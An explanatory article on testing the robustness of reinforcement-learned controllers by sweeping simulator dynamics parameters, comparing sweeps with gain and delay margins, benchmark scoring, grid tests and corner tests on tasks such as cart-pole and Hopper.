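# Measuring the robustness of reinforcement-learned controllers by sweeping dynamics parameters

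## What is a parameter sweep, and what does it measure?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. For robots, drones and other machines that move, this training usually takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would respond, because a simulated crash damages nothing. The simulator needs a value for every mass, friction coefficient, motor strength and delay, and the real machine will not match all of them. A parameter sweep is a common way to test how well the controller tolerates such mismatches. The tester changes one of these values in the simulator, runs the finished controller again and records how the score changes.

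### The pole on a cart

The cart-pole task is a standard example. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, which documents a public version, describes a pole hinged freely to a cart that runs along a frictionless track. At every step the controller receives four measurements (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. A step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a full run takes ten seconds, as *Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes. Random pushes earn about 20 to 25 per run on average, according to *Emergent Models* (2026), while a controller that solves the task earns roughly 500.

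The cart and pole are the plant, which is the physical system being controlled or a simulated model of it. The trained controller is called the policy, written π. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to actions. One run is an episode, and the total reward the policy collects in it is the return. Because the starting position varies at random, testers usually average the return over many episodes.

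A dynamics parameter is a number that sets how the plant responds, and its nominal value is the value on the standard, unperturbed plant. For cart-pole, *Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* (2019) lists a cart of 1 kg and a pole of 0.1 kg and 1 m, and then varies the two masses at test time to imitate the gap between model and reality. Collect all such numbers in a vector θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d), with nominal value θ⁰. The expected return of policy π on the plant with parameters θ is then

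J(π; θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step of the episode, and the average E runs over random starts and any noise. A one-at-a-time sweep of parameter i is the curve

S_i(v) = J(π; θ₁⁰, …, θ_{i−1}⁰, v, θ_{i+1}⁰, …, θ_d⁰),

in which v moves through a range and every other parameter stays nominal. In practice the curve consists of a handful of values of v, with a line drawn between them.

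The policy π is the same at every point of this curve. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), for instance, trains only on the nominal cart-pole, then tests the policy with the push force or the pole length multiplied by a scale factor. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) halves or doubles gravity, cart mass or pole mass one at a time, but it trains new policies on each altered plant. That experiment measures whether a learning algorithm still works under other physics, not how a policy trained on one plant performs on another.

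Researchers often use sweeps to compare methods. *safe-control-gym* (2021), an early benchmark of this sort, varied the pole length to test policies trained using PPO, a common learning algorithm, with and without domain randomization. Domain randomization draws dynamics parameters at random during training, usually anew for each episode. Policies trained with randomized pole lengths were more robust than those trained with plain PPO. More recently, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained cart-pole policies on a range of pole masses and lengths, then tested them with heavier poles, shorter poles and stronger gravity. The score was the mean episode length over 1,000 runs.

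A claim of robustness must specify the set of plants it covers, called the uncertainty set Θ. The worst-case return is the minimum of J(π; θ) over all θ in Θ. A sweep finds only the lowest return among the points the tester tried, each of which changes a single parameter from its nominal value.

### Return, stability and safety limits

Readers may draw conclusions about three separate things from a dip in the curve, or the lack of one: how much return the policy loses, whether the system stays stable, and whether it stays within safety limits. J measures only return, and even conclusions about return require care.

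The obvious measure of loss is J(π; θ⁰) − J(π; θ), but part of that difference may arise because the altered plant is harder for any controller. *The driver and the engineer*, by Bernat, Chen and colleagues, studies a small linear plant with one adjustable parameter α. Even the optimal controller, recomputed for each plant, has a cost about ten times higher at α = 0.02 or α = 8 than at α = 0.6. A sweep over α would therefore show a steep loss even for a policy that was optimal at every value. Comparing the swept policy with one trained for the altered plant separates the policy's shortcomings from the plant's added difficulty, but requires another training run for each point in the sweep.

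A system is stable if a small deviation from balance stays small and dies out without further disturbance, and unstable if the deviation grows. An episode of fixed length can be too short to show the difference. A cart that drifts steadily toward the end of its track, but takes twelve seconds to reach it, still earns the full return of 500 in a ten-second episode. Because the return is already at its maximum, the sweep curve stays flat while the controller's behaviour gets worse. Other measurements can detect this. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study that revisits cart-pole, reports the number of steps until the pole settles near upright separately from the error that remains afterwards. The policy that reached the target region soonest, after 70.4 steps on average, was not the fastest to settle there.

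Longer episodes do not remove the problem entirely, because many learning algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying the reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional linear plant for which the controller with the lowest discounted cost is unstable whenever γ lies between 0.02 and 0.12. A finite discounted cost guarantees only that γ^(k/2) times the state at step k shrinks towards zero, so the state itself can grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step. For γ = 0.99, a usual choice in practice, the state can still grow by almost 0.5 per cent per step, doubling about every 138 steps. The optimal controller is stable once γ is close enough to 1 (above 0.12 in this example), but a learned policy is rarely exactly optimal.

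A mean score alone does not show how much of it comes from failures. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports both a score and a failure rate for a two-link pole on a cart, with a constant sideways force applied to the upper link. The force is an outside disturbance rather than a dynamics parameter, but the test follows the same procedure as a sweep. The score is a cost, so lower is better, and a fall ends the episode with a one-time penalty of 10. The results for the paper's own training method are averaged over twenty training seeds, which are random starts that each yield a different policy. Raising the force from 4 to 6 increased the mean cost from 2.63 to 7.29 and the share of episodes that ended in a fall from 8 to 78 per cent. At force 4, falls can account for at most 0.8 of the 2.63, so most of the cost came from leaning, drifting and pushing. At force 6, most of it came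 from falling.

A safety limit is a bound on some quantity during the run, such as a joint speed or the cart's distance from a wall, and a policy can stay within it while failing at the task. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) counts a cart-pole manoeuvre as unsafe if the pole leans more than 20 degrees while the cart is more than 0.3 from the centre. The safest policy in its comparison never broke this rule but had almost no return, because it let the pole fall rather than risk moving the cart too far. A policy can also earn a high return while breaking a safety limit, because the standard cart-pole reward is the same for a pole held upright and one that swings to 11 degrees and back for ten seconds. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) handles this by plotting return and constraint satisfaction separately for one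 fixed policy as the plant changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) requires three groups of measurements from any controller meant for real use: how well it tracks its target, how hard it works the motors, and how much change in the plant it can withstand.

### The gain margin

For the last of these groups, classical control theory has had its own measures for decades. The simplest is the gain margin. Suppose the real plant responds g times as strongly to each command as the model does, for example because the motor is stronger or weaker than specified. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the gain margin by a lower limit g_L < 1 and an upper limit g_U > 1. The closed loop, which is the controller and plant connected together, is stable for every g between these limits and loses stability at each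 limit, except at a lower limit of zero or an upper limit of infinity.

Their worked example shows where such a statement comes from. The plant is 1/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), in the transfer-function notation of control theory, and the controller multiplies the error by 25. With a gain factor g, the behaviour of the loop depends on the roots of

s³ + 10s² + 10s + (10 + 25g).

A system with characteristic polynomial s³ + as² + bs + c, where all the coefficients are positive, has only decaying solutions exactly when ab > c. Here that means 100 > 10 + 25g, or g < 3.6. This proves that the solutions decay for every gain g from 0 up to 3.6, including values that nobody has tested.

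A sweep of the same loop at g = 1, 2, 3 and 4 would find three stable runs and one unstable run. The tester would know that stability ends somewhere between 3 and 4, but would have to assume that the loop is stable between 1 and 2. However, the sweep is more general than the gain margin. It needs only a simulator that runs, it works for nonlinear plants, and it can record return and safety limits, none of which the gain margin covers. The margin also holds only for the model used to calculate it, and only while everything except the gain stays fixed. The one-at-a-time sweep shares this last restriction.

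For most learned policies, there is little choice but to measure robustness by experiment. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) states that gain and delay margins are easy to compute for linear systems, hard for nonlinear ones and impossible without a model, and proposes estimating them experimentally. Work on proving stability for neural-network policies continues, but *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) still lists formal verification of such policies as an unsolved computational problem.

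### A near-optimal policy with almost no margin

A policy with an excellent return on the nominal plant can perform poorly on plants close to it. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) show this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by applying a learning algorithm to a control problem that John Doyle published in 1978. The plant is linear and unstable. Its state consists of two numbers, and the controller receives only a noisy measurement of one. The cost is quadratic in state and action. For problems of this type, known as linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG), theory gives the exact optimal controller, so one can check how close a learned policy comes to the optimum.

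The policy had four adjustable numbers, which the algorithm improved by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. To keep the computation short, the algorithm calculated each return exactly from the model instead of estimating it from simulated runs. This also avoided the usual sampling error.

| Venkataraman and Seiler | Optimal controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
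| Gains for which the loop is stable | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin (tolerated lag or lead) | ±0.070° | ±0.331° |

The learned policy becomes unstable if the motor is 1.1 per cent stronger or 3.7 per cent weaker than in the simulator, even though its objective value is within 8.3 per cent of the optimum, which most people would call a success. The optimal controller becomes unstable if the motor is just 0.07 per cent stronger.

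The upper limits on g can be checked from the steady-state gains. At the upper limit, a constant offset goes around the loop and returns the same size, so the product of g, the plant's steady-state gain and the controller's steady-state gain must equal 1. The published matrices give a gain of 1 for the plant and 0.9994 for the optimal controller, so the limit is 1.0006, which matches the published 1.0007 within rounding. For the learned policy, the published coefficients give a limit of 1.014. The last coefficient has only two decimals, and that rounding alone allows a limit between 1.009 and 1.018, a range that includes the published 1.0109.

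With the same matrices, the optimal controller and a gain 1 per cent above nominal, the loop is unstable, but a deviation takes about 85 steps, or 8.5 seconds, to double. In a ten-second episode it would grow to a little over twice its starting size. Venkataraman and Seiler's cost is an average over an endless run and would grow without bound, but a return summed over ten seconds might hardly change.

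Doyle's example shows that LQG controllers can have arbitrarily small margins. This proves that fragile near-optimal policies are possible, but not that they are common. The controller in the example observes only half of the state, which matters because the corresponding optimal controllers that receive the full state have provably good margins. Standard cart-pole supplies all four state variables, but the guarantee applies to the optimal linear controller and does not extend to a neural network that roughly imitates it.

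Their other example is perhaps more relevant to ordinary practice. Twenty-five training runs on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft produced policies with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072. Although the policies performed similarly on the nominal plant, the gain error they could withstand varied more than twentyfold, from about 1.3 per cent to about 31 per cent. These figures come from the disk margin, a stricter relative of the gain margin that also allows for shifts in timing.

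Adding noise to the nominal plant does not expose the weakness either. In Doyle's example, stronger random disturbances during training make the margins smaller, because a disturbance pushes the plant from outside, whereas a gain error changes how the plant responds to the controller's commands. Varying the gain during training, by up to 40 per cent either way, increased the margins but also raised the cost on the nominal plant. A test must also change the plant. Setting the gain 5 per cent above nominal would put both controllers in the table past their limit, provided the episode ran long enough for the deviation to grow.

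## How are sweeps run in practice?

Robot simulators make gain errors easy to test. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator behind several robot benchmarks, each motor has a gear value that sets how much force a command produces, so multiplying it by 1.1 creates a 10 per cent gain error. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 learning algorithms under this change and many others. One of its tasks, Hopper, is convenient for following a sweep from start to finish. A simulated one-legged robot must hop forward, using a policy that receives 11 measurements and drives three joints. A full episode lasts 1,000 steps of 8 milliseconds.

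### From a range of values to a score

The tester first decides which parameters to vary and how far. For Hopper, Chen and colleagues vary gravity, the robot's build (which they call morphology) and the motor gear. Each takes eight values besides the nominal one, from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal in steps of 0.1. Only one parameter changes at a time, so this gives 24 altered versions of Hopper.

Equal percentage steps are simple but do not reflect how wrong each parameter is likely to be. Gravity on Earth varies by less than 1 per cent, while a motor's strength can easily be 10 per cent below the value on its data sheet. Measurements on hardware give a better basis for the range. In another part of the same study, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements) controls a two-armed robot. In logs from the real robot, the execution delay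 was 83 milliseconds and the command noise was 0.020 radians. Both values are the second of four test levels, so the sweep includes conditions milder and harsher than the real ones.

Next, the tester freezes the policy. Chen and colleagues normally use the network from the end of training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls testing a frozen policy "post-training" and distinguishes it from an "in-training" setting, where the disturbance is present during both learning and testing. An in-training score mainly shows whether the algorithm can learn on a disturbed plant. A frozen policy no longer uses the reward, so to study disturbed rewards, Chen and colleagues corrupt the reward during training and test the resulting policy on the nominal plant.

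At each parameter value, they run five policies from different training seeds for 20 episodes each. The two numbers reduce different errors. Suppose the expected returns of policies from different seeds have variance σ_s², and the returns of one policy's episodes have variance σ_e². With S seeds and E episodes per seed, the variance of the overall average is

σ_s²/S + σ_e²/(S·E).

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. An average over 100 episodes still describes only five policies. When robustness varies as much between training runs as in Venkataraman and Seiler's aircraft example, a sample of five could easily miss the most fragile policies.

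Returns on different tasks have different scales, so benchmarks normalise them before averaging. Chen and colleagues use

score = 100 · (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min),

where R is the mean return and the other two values are fixed for each task. For Hopper, R_min is −20.27, the return of random actions, and R_max is 3,234.3, the return of an expert policy. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. Because the two reference returns stay the same on every altered plant, the score does not separate the policy's shortcomings from the plant's added difficulty.

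Another option is to divide performance under each disturbance by the policy's nominal performance. The vision-language-action policy kept 95 per cent of its nominal performance at the largest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent under the heaviest image blur. Such percentages are useful for comparing disturbances on a single policy, but they can mislead in comparisons between policies, because a policy that performs equally badly everywhere keeps 100 per cent.

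The tester can now plot the averages against the parameter value, usually with a band for the spread across policies. A benchmark with hundreds of these curves also needs to reduce each one to a single number. Common choices are the mean over the tested values, the minimum, and the share of runs that complete the task. Suppose a cart-pole policy balances for all 500 steps at seven pole masses but falls after 100 steps in every run at the eighth and heaviest. Its mean return is 450, its minimum is 100 and its success rate is 87.5 per cent. If the tester adds eight more masses close to nominal, where the policy also succeeds, the same policy's mean rises to 475 and its success rate to nearly 94 per cent.

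The minimum stays at 100 in this example, but it is biased downward when returns are noisy and episodes are few. The lowest average then often belongs to a parameter value where the policy had unlucky starts, so it tends to lie below the lowest expected return among the tested values.

Some benchmarks merge several sweeps into one score. RealAIGym, a project that runs robot-control competitions, has a double-pendulum leaderboard that tests 21 values of each model parameter and combines the results. If each value counts as a success or a failure, one failure in 21 lowers that parameter's score by less than 5 points out of 100. The combined score also doesn't show which parameter caused the loss.

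### How testers simulate a delay

A delay is harder to change than a mass, because a simulator normally passes measurements and commands on instantly. The simplest method is an action buffer, a queue that holds each command back for k control steps. If the policy chooses action a_t at step t, the plant receives

ã_t = a_{t−k}.

Chen and colleagues use the policy's first command during the first k steps, when the queue has no older command to release. The queue can only delay commands by whole multiples of the control step. On Hopper, a one-step queue delays every command by 8 milliseconds.

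Delaying the measurements allows finer steps. The simulator stores each observation with its time and estimates what a slower sensor would have reported by drawing a straight line between the two nearest entries. For a delay δ shorter than one control step h, the policy receives

õ_t = (1 − δ/h)·o_t + (δ/h)·o_{t−1}.

A delayed measurement can be estimated by linear interpolation between the last two steps. If a joint angle was 2 degrees at the previous step and is 3 degrees now, a policy with a delay of 2 milliseconds and a step of 8 milliseconds receives 2.75 degrees. Chen and colleagues draw such delays at random from 2 to 4, 4 to 8 or 8 to 16 milliseconds. The interpolation is probably a poor approximation when a foot strikes the ground between two measurements and the speeds change abruptly.

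If the policy has no memory, delaying its measurements by k whole steps is equivalent to delaying its commands by k steps, because the plant receives π(o_{t−k}) at step t in both cases.

Real control loops also run at uneven rates. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues can hold each command for a varying number of the simulator's internal time steps. Following Peng and colleagues (2018), they add a random extra time to the normal control period, then round the total to the nearest whole number of steps.

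Even short delays can greatly reduce performance. Hopper lost about two thirds of its score when commands arrived one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late, because a late correction to a hopping gait usually causes a fall. Among the algorithms that train by interacting with a simulator, a version of SAC (a common learning algorithm) with domain randomization performed best under delayed commands. Its training on Hopper varied gravity, morphology and motor gear by up to 10 per cent, but not delay. Robustness to one kind of change can therefore carry over to another, though a tester would have to check each case.

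### From mass and friction to uncertainty sets

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) ran an early set of sweeps in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that later benchmarks built on. Their method, RARL, trains the policy against an adversary, a second policy that pushes the robot and earns reward when the first one does badly. They reasoned that a wrong mass or friction value affects a robot much like an extra force, so a policy trained to resist the adversary's pushes should also tolerate wrong parameters. Mass and friction stayed at their nominal values throughout training, so the sweeps were a fair test of this idea.

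Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different seeds to account for the randomness of training. They first varied the mass of the pole in the cart-pole task and the mass of the torso in three walking or hopping tasks. They then varied the friction coefficient in the three tasks with ground contact. In both sweeps, the RARL policies kept a higher return than policies trained with TRPO, the base algorithm. The TRPO policies lost much of their return when friction differed from its training value. The researchers left a fifth task, a swimming robot, out of these tests because changes in mass and friction hardly affected it.

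Pinto and colleagues then varied torso mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and plotted the returns as a heatmap with one axis for each parameter. This is a grid test rather than a sweep. The RARL policies had the higher return at most combinations.

RARL already had part of its advantage on the nominal plant, where it did better than TRPO, averaged over the 50 policies, in all four tasks for which the paper plots training progress. A curve that is higher everywhere may therefore show that a method learns better in general. The drop from a policy's own nominal return is better evidence of robustness. The best single policies for Hopper are a fairer comparison in this respect, because their nominal returns were almost equal, at 3,590 for RARL and 3,614 for TRPO.

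Tanabe and colleagues (2022) later defined test ranges for one, two or three parameters per robot to evaluate M2TD3, a training method aimed at worst-case return. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, turned these ranges into a public benchmark. For HalfCheetah, the smallest set varies only friction, from 0.1 to 3.0. The second widens the friction range to 4.0 and adds torso mass, and the third adds the mass of the back thigh:

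| HalfCheetah, three-parameter set | Nominal value | Tested range | Multiple of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.4 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.25 to 10 |
| Torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7.0 | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| Back thigh mass | 1.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.07 to 1.96 |

These ranges are very uneven. The torso can lose 98 per cent of its mass but gain only 10 per cent, while friction can rise tenfold. For Hopper, the published torso range is 0.1 to 3.0, below the nominal mass of 3.53, so every Hopper in the two- and three-parameter tests has a lighter torso than normal. A policy's score on such a set is weak evidence of how it would handle a heavier robot, such as one carrying a load.

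Zouitine and colleagues divide each range into equal steps and test every combination. With one parameter this procedure is an ordinary sweep, and with two or three it is a grid test. Their published comparison uses the three-parameter sets, with ten training seeds and five episodes per seed at each point. They report the lowest return on the grid as well as the average, and normalise both so that TD3, a standard algorithm trained only on the nominal plant, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. These are the averages over five robots:

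| Training method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking of methods depends on the score, so calling one method "more robust" than another is ambiguous unless the score is specified. RARL beats TD3 in the worst case but loses to it on average. M2TD3 ranks first in the worst case and domain randomization ranks first on average over the set, which makes sense because each method is trained for the score on which it ranks first.

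The normalisation also makes some results look more precise than they are. It expresses scores in units of the difference between M2TD3 and TD3, and for a humanoid robot learning to stand up, that difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. The worst-case scores on this task are 1 ± 3.32 for M2TD3 and 0 ± 2.27 for TD3, so they do not establish that either method is better.

Other benchmarks vary more than physical parameters. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison, the Real-World RL suite of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020) included delays and combinations of disturbances. Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium offers more than sixty tasks in which testers can disturb the measurements, the actions or the plant. The disturbances can be random or chosen to harm the policy's performance, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

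With so many options, a phrase like "tested with 20 per cent more friction" is not enough to specify a test. Chen and colleagues therefore describe each test by where the disturbance enters, which quantity it changes, how it is generated, its size and how often its value is redrawn. They also record the random seed and, if the size changes during the episode, the schedule it follows.

### 220 conditions, one change at a time

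RobustRLlib applies the one-at-a-time design on a large scale. Its main comparison tests six standard algorithms and 14 robust ones under 220 conditions, each with one factor altered. Half are for online algorithms, which learn by interacting with a simulator, and half are for offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Each algorithm therefore faces 110 conditions, and with five seeds per condition and 20 episodes per seed, it runs 11,000 test episodes. A much smaller, separate set of tests changes several factors at once.

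Three simulated walking or hopping robots account for 144 of the 220 conditions. Another eight conditions leave the plant unchanged and interfere with the policy's commands in a maze task. To keep the largest groups from dominating the result, Chen and colleagues average first within each factor, then over the factors of a task, and finally over tasks with equal weight.

They also sort the conditions into four levels of severity. On the three walking or hopping robots, these levels correspond to changes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent in either direction. Elsewhere they mean something different, as these examples from the online half show:

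| Change from nominal, in per cent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, motor gear | ±10 | ±20 | ±30 | ±40 |
| Robot arm, motor gear | −60 | −80 | −90 | +100 |
| Maze, motor gear | −20 | +20 | +40 | −40 |
| Racing car, surface friction | ±10 | +20 | −20 | −30 and −40 |

The arm's motors lose 60 per cent of their strength at the mildest level, which is more than Hopper's lose at the most severe level. In the maze, levels 1 and 2 are equally far from nominal in opposite directions. A result for "level 4" is therefore an average over quite different distances from nominal.

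The robust algorithms score higher than the standard ones on average at every level, but their lead shrinks as the plant moves further from the nominal one, from 10.3 points at level 1 to 5.1 at level 4. On this scale, random actions or a similar floor score 0 and a strong reference policy scores 100. Both groups lose points as the changes grow. The lead would shrink somewhat anyway if both were approaching the score of a policy that fails immediately, because scores that low leave little room for a difference. Part of the lead comes from the base algorithms rather than from the robustness methods.

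On the walking and hopping robots, the domain-randomized version of SAC trains with gravity, morphology and gear between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal. Level 1 therefore tests it at the edge of its training range, and only the other three levels test it outside that range.

### Learned controllers against a linear-quadratic regulator

Benchmarks like these compare learning algorithms. Agyei and colleagues added a classical controller and measured gain and delay margins instead of sweeping a parameter. The delay margin is the longest delay the closed loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A delay of τ seconds shifts the phase of a signal of frequency ω by ωτ radians, so the delay margin is the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency, where the loop's gain equals 1. A controller that reacts more slowly usually has a lower crossover frequency and can tolerate a longer delay.

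The classical controller was a linear-quadratic regulator with an added term that accumulates past tracking errors, known as LQI. It minimised the same cost function that served, with its sign reversed, as the reward for four learning algorithms. One of the plants consists of two masses joined by a spring, with the motor pushing the first mass. The published gain margins for this plant are in decibels; as plain factors, they come to:

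| Two masses and a spring | LQI | DDPG | PPO | TD-MPC2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper gain limit | 11.4 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| Delay margin (seconds) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

If the motor gain were increased in steps of 10 per cent, as in the Hopper test, all five loops would remain stable at 1.1. DDPG would fail at 1.2, PPO at 1.3 and the other two learned controllers at 1.4. Such margins are exact only for linear loops, so for neural networks they are at best a guide to behaviour near the operating point.

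LQI also had the largest gain margin on the other two simulated plants, a chemical reactor and an underwater vehicle. On all three plants, however, the controller with the fastest response had the shortest delay margin, and the slowest had the longest. LQI was the fastest on the two masses and the slowest on the other two plants. Speed of response therefore explains the differences in delay tolerance better than whether a controller was learned or derived from a model.

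Agyei and colleagues also ran one much harsher test on the underwater vehicle. They limited how far and how fast the rudder could move, commanded a larger turn, and added measurement noise, an outside disturbance and dynamics missing from the controllers' model. The four learned controllers had not been trained under such conditions. They overshot the target by 20 to 58 per cent but then settled close to it. LQI, which had the largest gain and delay margins on the nominal vehicle, oscillated with growing amplitude.

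The missing dynamics are unlikely to be the main reason LQI failed. Their transfer function is 225/(s² + 12s + 225), which at low frequencies acts like a delay of 12/225, or about 0.05 seconds, well below LQI's delay margin of 0.69 seconds on this vehicle. Agyei and colleagues attribute the failure to windup, in which the accumulated error keeps growing while the rudder is already at its limit, so the controller corrects far too late. Engineers normally add a mechanism to prevent this, but the LQI controller in the test had none. The result is good evidence that margins computed without actuator limits can be badly misleading, but weaker evidence that learned controllers are more robust than a classical controller with protection against windup.

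## How much of the parameter space does a sweep cover?

The Hopper sweep described above tests 25 plants, including the nominal one. A full grid with nine values each for gravity, morphology and motor gear has 9³ = 729 plants. The sweep leaves out 704 of these, all with at least two parameters away from nominal.

One-at-a-time sweeps of d parameters, each with m values including the nominal one, test 1 + d(m − 1) points, while a full grid tests m^d. For example, varying six parameters of the cart-pole (cart mass, pole mass, pole length, push force, gravity and delay) at 11 values each gives 61 points for the sweeps and 11⁶ = 1,771,561 for the grid. At 100 episodes per point, the sweeps need 6,100 episodes and the grid about 177 million. If each episode lasts ten seconds and the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time, the sweeps take about a minute and the grid about three weeks.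 With ten parameters, the sweeps still take under two minutes, but the grid takes more than 800 years.

Published grid tests therefore stay small. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe et al., 2022), which introduced M2TD3, used ten values per parameter and 30 episodes per point. That gave 10, 100 or 1,000 points for one, two or three parameters, and none of its 19 tasks varied more than three. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) follows the same protocol with three parameters. A three-parameter test takes 30,000 episodes for each policy, and a six-parameter test would take 30 million.

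The cart-pole sweeps cover 61 points, about one in 29,000 of those on the grid. Any conclusion drawn from them about the rest of the box (all combinations in which each parameter stays within its own range) depends on what the tester assumes about the return between and beyond these points.

### If the effects add

Two parameters interact if changing both has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. If no parameters interact, the sweep curves S_i determine the return everywhere:

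J(π; θ) = J(π; θ⁰) + Σ_i [S_i(θ_i) − J(π; θ⁰)].

The 61 points then determine the return at all 1,771,561 grid points. A policy that passes every sweep can still fail at some combinations. Suppose a policy earns 500 on the nominal cart-pole, the pass mark is 400, and the lowest return in each of the six sweeps is 440. The policy passes every single-parameter test, but setting any two parameters to their worst values lowers the return to 380, and setting all six lowers it to 140. A tester who trusts the assumption should therefore add up the losses instead of reading each curve separately.

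Exact additivity is implausible for a return with a floor and a ceiling. If each of six parameters alone lowered the return from 500 by 100, the formula would predict a return of −100, which is impossible on a task that never gives negative rewards. If all six curves were flat at 500, the formula would predict a perfect score on every plant in the box, even though the ceiling may hide a growing weakness in the controller. A tester can check the assumption by running a few combined perturbations and comparing the results with the formula. One clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

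### If the set of passing plants is convex

A weaker assumption is that the set of passing plants is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Under this assumption, a policy that passes at both ends of every sweep must also pass everywhere in the convex hull of those endpoints, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

To find the size of this hull, let u_i be the deviation of parameter i from nominal, as a fraction of the distance to the end of its sweep. The hull consists of the plants with

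|u₁| + |u₂| + … + |u_d| ≤ 1.

This region fills 1/d! of the box. In the coordinates u_i, the part of the box where every parameter is at or above nominal is a cube of side 1. The cube divides into d! pieces of equal volume, one for each ordering of the coordinates by size. A volume-preserving linear map turns any of these pieces into the region where the coordinates sum to at most 1, so that region fills 1/d! of the cube. The same holds for every other combination of parameters above and below nominal, so the fraction is 1/d! even if the nominal plant is not in the middle of the box.

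The hull fills half the box for two parameters, a sixth for three, and only 1/720, or 0.14 per cent, for six. The inequality limits the sum of the modelling errors, each measured as a fraction of its swept range. If the policy passes every sweep out to ±30 per cent, the assumption covers a plant on which all six parameters are off by 5 per cent, since 6 × 5/30 = 1, but not one on which all six are off by 6 per cent.

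Testing the corners of the box covers much more of it under the same assumption. Their convex hull is the whole box, so a policy that passes at all 2⁶ = 64 corners passes everywhere. This takes only three more points than the sweeps. However, each added parameter doubles the number of corners but adds only ten sweep points, so ten parameters need 1,024 corners versus 101 sweep points, and twenty need over a million versus 201.

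Control engineers routinely use corner tests. *Linear Stability Analysis of an INDI Pitch-Rate Controller under Model Mismatch* (2026) checks candidate controllers for a tilt-rotor drone at every corner of the box of uncertain plant parameters, and notes that the number of corners doubles with each added parameter. Bates, Mannchen and colleagues explain in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* that European aircraft manufacturers have long used the same approach to show that a flight control system is safe, testing every combination of the extreme values at each point on a grid of flight conditions.

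Bates and colleagues compared the corner test with µ-analysis, which also searches inside the box for the worst combination of errors in a linear model. They applied both methods to the pitch control of a research Harrier jump jet, with five uncertain parameters and seven flight conditions. At three of the seven conditions the worst combination was not at a corner, so the corner test overstated the stability margin. In one case the worst values of the aircraft's moment of inertia and centre of gravity were 9 and 14 per cent of the way from nominal to their limits, while the corner test had picked the full limit for both. The error changed the size of the margin but not the basic verdict, since the aircraft met a separate stability requirement at all seven conditions and both methods gave almost the same result for it.

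A corner test can miss instability altogether, even on a linear plant. Take two quantities that each decay at rate 1, and let a parameter q between 0 and 1 set how strongly they feed each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4(1 − q)·x₂,  dx₂/dt = 4q·x₁ − x₂.

At q = 0 and q = 1, only one quantity influences the other, and both decay to zero. The system is stable exactly when 16q(1 − q) < 1, so it is unstable for every q between about 0.07 and 0.93. Kharitonov proved in 1978 that four corner polynomials determine stability when each coefficient of the characteristic polynomial varies independently. There is no such shortcut in general when the entries of a matrix vary. In *Stability of a polytope of matrices*, Barmish, Fu and Saleh (1988) gave counterexamples to three conjectures that would have extended results of this kind.

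Convexity is even less certain for learned policies. The set of passing plants is convex for every pass mark only if the return never dips and then recovers along any straight line through the box. Tanabe and colleagues expected several separate low points, so their training method tracks five candidates for the worst plant. While one of their policies was training on HalfCheetah, with friction between 0.1 and 4.0, the worst tested value switched between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. Testing only the two ends would have missed the worst case whenever it was 0.5. This happened during training, so finished policies may not behave the same way, but it is a reason to test for convexity rather than assume it.

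The points in the middle of a sweep can show that the set of passing parameter values is not convex, because a failure between two passing points rules convexity out. If the set is convex, these points are redundant, since the 12 endpoints have the same convex hull as all 61 points. Running the sweeps and the corners together takes 125 points, a tiny fraction of the grid.

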